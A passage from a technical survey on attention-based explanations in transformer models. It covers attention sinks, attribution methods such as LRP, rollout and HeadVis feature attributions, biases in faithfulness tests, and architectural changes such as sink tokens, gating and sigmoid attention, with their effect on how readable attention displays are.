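LRP has also outperformed rollout outside language. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested attribution methods on transformers that process gene activity in individual cells, by masking the genes each method ranked highest. AttnLRP scored higher than rollout in all three comparisons (1.283 vs 0.017, 0.945 vs −0.002, and 5.140 vs 0.885). In one model, replacing AttnLRP with another propagation rule hardly changed the ranking of genes within a cell (ρ = 0.999), so the choice of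 rule doesn't always matter as much as it did for BERT.

Deletion tests can overstate the importance of sinks. A study by You and colleagues removed a token by masking it, which takes it out of every softmax. This is a reasonable way to test whether an ordinary word mattered, but masking a sink also rescales the other weights. The first token of a book could therefore seem essential to Llama-2-13B, although it would probably seem unimportant if the test replaced it with a line break.

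*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* describes a way to separate the effect of a token's content from the effect of the attention it takes. A researcher can blank out tokens and either let the model recompute its attention weights or hold them at their original values. With fixed weights, the output changes mainly because the tokens' content is missing. The fixed version seems more suitable for attention sinks in a display meant to show which words the model relied on.

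### A test that random scores can win

The same paper shows that a method can do well on a faithfulness test simply because the test keeps more of the input. An older test by Zhao and Shan keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, then measures how much of the original output remains. For a 200-word review, the test keeps about 80 words if the scores average 0.4 and about 20 if they average 0.1.

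The results for film reviews and a Llama model were as follows:

| Source of the scores | Words kept, on average | Score on the older test |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random numbers beat every method except Grad-ELLM, the paper's own proposal, which also kept far more words than the others. To make the comparison fair, the paper raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

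$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.01 average 0.41. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The order of the tokens stays the same.

With this correction, random numbers came last on average for both models in the main comparison, a Llama and a Mistral. The other methods' averages over five datasets were close together, ranging from 0.459 to 0.505 on one model and from 0.419 to 0.467 on the other. Last-layer attention scored 0.493 and 0.461, so it was almost as good as the best method at identifying words that are enough to preserve the output.

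Attention did worse on the reverse test, which removes the high-scoring words and measures the damage to the model's output. It scored slightly below random numbers on one model (0.768 against 0.779) and slightly above them on the other (0.507 against 0.499). Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention scores, did best on both models (0.919 and 0.520).

Even the corrected tests don't show that any of these methods reliably picks out the few decisive words. Most did better than random numbers only when the test kept, or removed, more than half of the text. The paper suggests this may be because the model needs a lot of context for these tasks, or because the methods put their top words in the wrong order.

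### Why this answer and not another?

Users often want to know why a model gave a wrong answer instead of the right one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to explain the difference in score between the token that started the mistake and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, which should remove some of the credit given to tokens the model uses in every answer.

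Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on tasks that involved following instructions, solving mathematics problems, writing code or acting as agents. Only about a fifth of the failures were suitable for analysis, from 17.0% for the agent tasks to 40.7% for mathematics. Many of the others had no single token where the answer went wrong, or no alternative that corrected it. The criteria were deliberately strict, so a tool with looser criteria could cover more failures, but with less certainty that it was explaining the actual mistake. They conclude that the attributions were informative for some failures but not all.

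Chen and colleagues also found it useful to compare inputs. They studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. Some parts of the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt. When the researchers switched to similar prompts that didn't involve this task, those parts kept their credit, while the parts known to perform the task lost most of theirs.

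High credit can therefore reflect something the model always does. A user who sees attributions for only one review can't tell whether it does, but could compare them with those for "The film was brilliant".

In a long answer where a language model writes out its reasoning, the conclusion may depend mostly on the model's own earlier sentences. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that existing methods usually count only the prompt's direct influence on each generated token. Their method also counts influence that passes through earlier generated text. If an intermediate sentence accounts for 70% of the influence on a conclusion, and one line of the prompt accounts for 90% of the influence on that sentence, the method credits the line with 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the influence on the conclusion, plus any direct influence.

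They report that this improved the faithfulness of attributions by up to 40% on average. The method can start from almost any attribution score, but it sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1, so it can't show that a line of the prompt counted against the conclusion. If the starting scores give too much credit to a sink, the multiplication could compound the error, as it does in rollout.

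### Explaining the attention itself

All the measures so far score each token's influence on an output. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) develop attributions that explain why a head attended to a token and what information it took from that token. They break down the vectors in Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are recurring patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". They find these features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained for the purpose.

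A head's score for two positions is a product of their vectors, so it can be written as a sum over pairs of features. If *u<sub>a</sub>* are the feature vectors at the attending position and *w<sub>b</sub>* those at the attended position, then, ignoring scaling,

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_a \sum_b u_a^\top W_{QK}\, w_b + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where *W<sub>QK</sub>* combines the matrices that produce queries and keys. Each term is a query-key attribution and shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score.

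For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attention display can show a heavy line from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", but not why the head attends to it. The query-key attributions suggest that several heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts.

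To find out what a head's attention contributed, they use a second measure, which they call a head loading. For a feature with activation *a<sub>s</sub>* and vector *v<sub>s</sub>* at the attended position, and a feature with activation *a<sub>t</sub>* and vector *v<sub>t</sub>* in the next layer at the attending position, it is

$$a_s\, a_t \,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s\big)\cdot \alpha$$

where *V<sub>h</sub>* and *O<sub>h</sub>* are the head's value and output matrices. Like norm-based analysis, this multiplies the attention weight by what the value vector contributes, but it counts only the part that points towards the feature in question. A sink with a weight of 0.8 gets a loading near zero if its value vector has nothing to do with that feature.

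In another example, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from the position of "banana". But different heads carried that input, because one group of heads attends when the colour fits the object and another when it doesn't. A display that shaded each word by a single influence score might highlight "banana" both times without showing the user how the model reached opposite answers.

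The method has an important gap for sinks. It explains the score before the softmax, but a sink may have a high weight mainly because no other token scored well. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other scores by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. The features also don't capture everything in the vectors, and in some examples the part they missed hid the next step of the explanation.

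### "Ivory" and "a"

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) built these attributions into a tool for investigating attention heads. A user chooses a head, browses texts in which it is especially active and clicks on a pair of tokens. Query-key attributions then show why the head attended from one to the other. Output-value attributions show which features the head read at the attended position and which it wrote at the attending position.

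One of their cases shows why the word that a display links to with a heavy line may not be what matters. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. A user of an ordinary display would probably dismiss this link as meaningless or assume "a" is an attention sink.

The strongest query-key attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so Luger and colleagues looked for a head that could have put the feature there. They found one in an earlier layer. It attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the text, and wrote Zambian features at "a".

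Luger and colleagues suspected that the later head links a country to something that doesn't belong to it. Each of 185 test sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. If the same pattern explained the attention to "a", that attention should disappear when the country matched. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10.

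The visible word "a" was the same in every version, so it can't explain the drop. Together with the feature attributions and the earlier head, the replacement is good evidence that "a" stored information about Zambia, though it doesn't prove this on its own. The explanation is still incomplete. When the team tried 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below the 0.87 for Ivory Coast. Many of the head's other examples also didn't clearly fit the pattern.

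None of the repairs for sinks would have helped here. A tag or a rule that hid common words might have removed the most informative line in the display. Norm-based analysis could have shown that the vector at "a" was large, but not that it contained information about Zambia.

Even feature attributions can seem complete when they aren't. Another head links the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and its attributions suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention weights nor the attributions had revealed this limit.

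### What the measures cost

Norm-based analysis and rollout need little beyond one ordinary run of the model. Gradients and LRP add a backward pass, and integrated gradients need several (the comparison with Grad-ELLM used 16 steps). Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every token. The agent tasks that Tan and colleagues analysed averaged 12,374 tokens, so scoring every token in a task of that length would take more than 12,000 runs. However, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that this kind of test needs no access to gradients, so it can be used when a company provides a model's output probabilities but not the model itself.

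LRP also takes programming effort, because each type of operation needs its own rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version that works on basic operations and needs no model-specific code. It covered 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and sound. This solves most of the engineering problem but doesn't show which rule is right. Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can say what an LRP score means or which rule is better, because different rules give different scores.

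Feature attributions require the most resources because someone must first train sparse autoencoders or similar networks for the model. The public version of HeadVis includes the interface, but users have to connect it to their own model. It also lacks some of the functions used in the Zambia example, such as typing in a new sentence.

### Do they help users?

It isn't clear that anyone has tested whether these measures help users of an attention interface. Luger and colleagues report what they found with their own tool. Their findings show that the tool can help the experts who built it, but not how other people would interpret the same screens. The Grad-ELLM paper acknowledges that it tested only faithfulness, and that without large user studies it is hard to say whether people understand dense or sparse highlights better.

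Experiments with shaded words give some reason to doubt that other measures would make a better display. LIME and SHAP scores did about as well as attention weights in Bhan and colleagues' experiment, and word length still affected people's ratings when Schuff and colleagues used integrated gradients. Even if a more faithful measure corrected the scores, people could still misread the shading.

Some of the better measures are also harder to read. An attention weight is never negative, but an LRP score can be, so users must understand that a dark blue word counted against the verdict and a dark red one in favour. Contrastive scores require users to keep a second output in mind. With a display of features, users have to trust the label "Zambian" on the word "a", which they can't check by reading the text.

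## Can a model be changed so that its attention is easier to read?

Designers who can train a model could also change how it attends. Vig noticed that many GPT-2 heads put all their attention on the first token, and he thought this happened when the text didn't contain what the head responds to. In 2019, he proposed adding a "dedicated null position" to receive such attention. He didn't know whether this would improve the model's performance, but he expected it to make the model easier to interpret, because users could distinguish this null attention from attention to the first word itself.

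Vig did not test the idea, but researchers have since tried several versions of it and designs that give a head other ways to do nothing. The table shows how each would change the display of a head that is almost idle.

| Design | Where the surplus weight goes | Display of an almost idle head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | An existing token, such as BOS | BOS is dark and the words are pale |
| Sink token or learned key | An extra column | The extra column is dark and the words are pale |
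| Registers (vision models) | Extra tokens beside the image patches | The registers are dark and the patches are pale |
| Gated attention | Any token, since the row still sums to 1 | Words can be dark although the head adds almost nothing |
| Sigmoid in place of softmax | Nowhere, since the row need not sum to 1 | Every token is pale |

### A column for surplus attention

The simplest version of Vig's idea adds one learned key to each head. If *s<sub>i,j</sub>* is the scaled score of token *j* and *s<sub>i,\*</sub>* is the score of the extra key, the weights become

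$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\exp(s_{i,*}) + \sum_m \exp(s_{i,m})}$$

With an extra key, the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1, and the display can show the remainder in a separate column. When Gu and colleagues fixed the extra key's value vector at zero, the surplus attention moved to that key without hurting performance. A user of such a model would know that the extra column adds nothing to the attention output, but could never be certain of this for the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token.

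They also tried a learned value vector for the extra key, and a learned token in front of every text. Both worked about as well as the zero vector, and the extra position was a sink in 73% to 74% of heads. When they added a learned value vector without a key, the first token was still a sink in about 18% of heads, as in the ordinary model, so moving the surplus attention requires the key.

These figures also suggest that users would see more sink-dominated rows in the modified model than in the original, though the sink would at least always be in the same place and labeled as a sink. A designer couldn't delete the extra column from the trained model to make the words darker, because Gu and colleagues report that removing it makes the model perform much worse.

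A fixed sink could help even more in a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of mask tokens and fills them in over many steps. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Is Enough* that the sinks in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, move from step to step. A user who compared two steps might think the model's attention had shifted to a different part of the text, when only the sink had moved.

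Their remedy is to add one token that every other token can attend to, but that can attend only to itself, so unlike a separator in BERT, it can't collect information about the text. They compared it with gated attention, which lets a head scale down its own output. The scores below are averages over eight tests of reading, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Diffusion model | Unchanged | With sink token | With gated attention |
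|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, converted from an ordinary language model | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, converted from an ordinary language model | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

The sink token improved the average score each time, though not every individual score. Moving it to the end of the text or adding more such tokens made little difference. Fixing its value vector at zero preserved the gains, so they don't depend on what the token contains. The researchers didn't test models above 1.5 billion parameters, and they measured performance, not how readable the attention became.

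### Registers can carry information

Vision models can have extra tokens too. Darcet and others introduced "registers", learned tokens that the model processes alongside the image patches. Fesser and colleagues found that in a version of DINOv2 with registers, the registers took over most of the sink attention from the patches and the classification token. An attention map drawn over the image would have fewer dark spots on plain background, since the registers aren't part of the image.

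A tool that leaves out the registers may leave out something the model uses, because some of the register sinks were broadcasting sinks, though most were idle. The sink token in *One Token Is Enough* avoids part of this problem because it can't attend to the text.

### Gates the display doesn't show

Qiu and others proposed gated attention for large language models in 2025, in a paper whose title promises models that are "attention-sink-free". The gate comes after the attention weights. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the vector at position *i*, written as a row, the head's output becomes

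$$o'_i = \sigma(x_i W_g) \odot \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} v_j$$

where *W<sub>g</sub>* is a learned matrix, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. A head that has nothing to add can close its gate instead of attending to a sink.

Gating could make the display harder to read. Each row of attention weights still sums to 1, so an idle head may spread all its weight over ordinary words. Suppose two heads both give "dull" half of their attention, but one gate multiplies its head's output by 0.9 and the other by 0.02. The displays would be identical, although the first head would add 45 times as much if the value vectors were the same. Hiding BOS and rescaling the other weights causes the same confusion, but in a gated model it comes from the model's own attention weights. A tool for gated models should probably also show how much of each head's output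 gets through the gate.

Gating may not remove the dark columns. Fesser and colleagues counted the sinks in vision models they trained with and without gates. Gating reduced idle sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, but it increased broadcasting sinks, the kind that contributes something, from 0.09 to 3.80. A user would therefore see more dark columns.

Fesser and colleagues then added a separate pathway for shared information. In each layer, this pathway combines information from all positions into one vector and adds a scaled copy to each position. A training penalty discourages the attention heads from doing the same job.

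| Vision model | Broadcasting sinks per image | Accuracy on ImageNet (classifying images) | Score on VOC (labelling regions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.601 |
| With gating | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.595 |
| With the pathway | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.527 |
| With both | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.610 |

The model with the fewest broadcasting sinks performed worst, so designers can't assume that a model with cleaner attention maps is a better model.

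The pathway also carries information that the attention map doesn't show. In the artificial broadcasting task, the pathway and the penalty reduced the largest share of attention that any token received in the second layer from 0.91 to 0.06, and the model performed about as well as before. Disabling attention then had little effect, while disabling the pathway removed the copied content. A user who looked only at the attention map would conclude that no token was especially important, although one token still influenced every position.

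### Weights that need not sum to 1

Replacing the softmax removes the surplus itself. The sigmoid function turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 without regard to the other scores:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s_{i,j})}$$

The softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12 for scores of 2 and 0, and the same weights for scores of −8 and −10. The sigmoid gives 0.88 and 0.50 for the first pair, and about 0.0003 and 0.00005 for the second. With the sigmoid, a row can therefore be pale throughout when nothing matches the query, as a user would expect of an idle head.

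This advantage depends on displaying the weights unchanged. If a tool rescaled the weights for scores of −8 and −10 to sum to 1, they would become 0.88 and 0.12 again. Without rescaling, however, a row can sum to more than 1, so users could no longer read a weight as a share.

Gu and colleagues found that, in models with a billion parameters, replacing the softmax with a sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a first-token sink from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss only from 3.07 to 3.10. They rescaled the sigmoid weights before counting sinks, so the first token had lost its dominance even relative to the other tokens. Some other replacements allow negative weights, which would need a second colour in the display. These also had almost no sinks, but in small models their loss was 3.85 to 3.99, compared with 3.73 for the softmax.

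### Misplaced or borrowed attention

Researchers disagree most about changing attention in models that answer questions about images. These models turn an image into tokens and pass them to a language model along with the question. A few image tokens, usually in the background, often receive much of the attention regardless of the question.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, treat this attention as wasted. When they stopped the text from attending to these visual sinks, the model performed about as well as before, but masking the same number of random image tokens did serious harm. They therefore take a share *p* of the attention on all sinks, both visual and textual, and give it to the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights:

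$$\alpha'_{i,j} = \alpha_{i,j} + p\,S_i \cdot \frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{N_i}$$

Here *S<sub>i</sub>* is the total weight that position *i* gives to sinks, and *N<sub>i</sub>* is the total it gives to image tokens that aren't sinks. Suppose a head gives 0.55 to the text sink, 0.05 to a visual sink, 0.10 to an object, 0.10 to the rest of the image and 0.20 to other text. With *p* = 0.6, the value Kang and colleagues used, the weights on the object and the rest of the image both rise to 0.28, so the image gets more attention but the object stands out from the rest of it no more than before.

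Without retraining, this method improved all six tested models on all ten general benchmarks. The gains on nine of these ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.1 to 2.3 for the stronger Qwen2-VL-7B. The method works only in selected heads that already attend mostly to informative parts of the image. When the researchers applied it to every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped producing usable answers.

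Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten newer models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* and reached a different conclusion. They found that the key of a visual sink points in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention to the image. They then removed the visual sinks by changing only the part of each key along this shared direction.

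In the four models where visual sinks were strong and every layer could attend to the whole input, the edit raised the text sink's share of attention by 0.10 to 0.21 but added almost nothing to the share on the object in question. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the probabilities of the first answer token barely changed. Before the edit, the visual sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image in the layer where they were strongest, but accounted for only 3% to 16% of the attention output's size.

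Zhang, Martin and colleagues conclude that visual sinks borrow attention from the text sink. The softmax alone would produce much of this result. If one token's score falls and the others stay the same, all the other weights grow by the same factor, so the largest of them gains the most. The result therefore doesn't show that the attention originally belonged to the text sink, although the matching keys make this more plausible.

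Both studies found that these sinks contribute little, but they differ on whether that attention should go to the image instead. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same. This is evidence against the general claim that the models answer badly because sinks take attention from the object.

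This result doesn't refute Kang and colleagues' gains, because the two experiments moved different attention. Kang and colleagues chose heads in which visual sinks were fairly weak, so much of the attention they moved probably came from the text sink. The two experiments also used different models and tests. Giving the image more attention may help some models even if visual sinks never took attention from it.

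Google's Gemma-4 models are an exception. In most of their layers, the question can attend only to nearby tokens, so it can't reach the text sink. Image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary size. Removing these sinks didn't make the attention map clearer and noticeably changed the answers in some cases, so they are not just clutter.

### Why the map looks better

In the four models where the edit worked best, the most attended image token was never on the object before the edit, but was on it in 16% to 72% of images afterwards. A user could easily think that the edit had moved the model's attention to the object, even though the attention on the object had hardly changed.

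An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the edit reduces a visual sink's weight from 0.20 to zero. The other weights then grow by a quarter, but a map of the image alone changes much more:

| Token (invented example) | Weight before | Weight after | Share of image map before | Share of image map after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.56 | 0.70 | not shown | not shown |
| Visual sink | 0.20 | 0.00 | 71% | 0% |
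| Object | 0.04 | 0.05 | 14% | 50% |
| Rest of the image | 0.04 | 0.05 | 14% | 50% |
| Other text | 0.16 | 0.20 | not shown | not shown |

The object's share of the map more than triples, while total attention to the image falls from 0.28 to 0.10. If the answers also stay the same, the edit has improved the map but not how the model uses the image, which is closer to hiding an attention sink than to correcting the model. Zhang, Martin and colleagues therefore use the edited model only to draw the map and the unedited model to answer the question.

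The cleaned map is still useful for choosing what to show the model. When the model becomes uncertain, the program uses the map to select a crop of the original image and shows it to the model. In 28 comparisons, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 2.9 points with the original map. With Qwen3-VL-8B on one benchmark, crops chosen with the original map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for the cleaned map.

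This shows that the cleaned map often highlights the part of the image that matters to the question, but it doesn't show that the model used that part in its first answer. Ray and colleagues' model attended to the right truck but still named the wrong type. A more direct test of faithfulness would measure whether covering the highlighted region changes the answer more often than covering a random region of the same size.

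### What a cleaner row leaves unsolved

None of these studies seems to have tested whether people understand the new displays better. Some masked sinks or changed their value vectors to test what the sinks contribute, but they did not test whether the remaining weights explain an answer more faithfully. Vig expected that a null position would make a model more interpretable, but this remains unconfirmed.

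A null column would probably not be enough. It would separate surplus attention from attention to the first word, but the other weights would still not reflect the value vectors or how information mixes between layers. Jain and Wallace's recurrent models had no beginning-of-sequence token to absorb attention, yet their weights often did not match other measures of importance.

Someone building an interface for a finished model also can't make most of these changes. The diffusion models with sink tokens needed training on 30 to 100 billion tokens of text, and even a small change to how attention works can make an existing model fail. Editing the keys requires no training and only one extra run, but the tool needs access to the model's internal vectors, which a company that sells access to its model may not provide.

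A designer choosing between finished models could pick one with weaker sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that visual sinks took 2% of the attention to the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same vision encoder but a different language model. But even in InternVL3-8B, a line break in the instructions received 62% of the question's attention, so a map of the image alone would look clean but leave out most of that attention.
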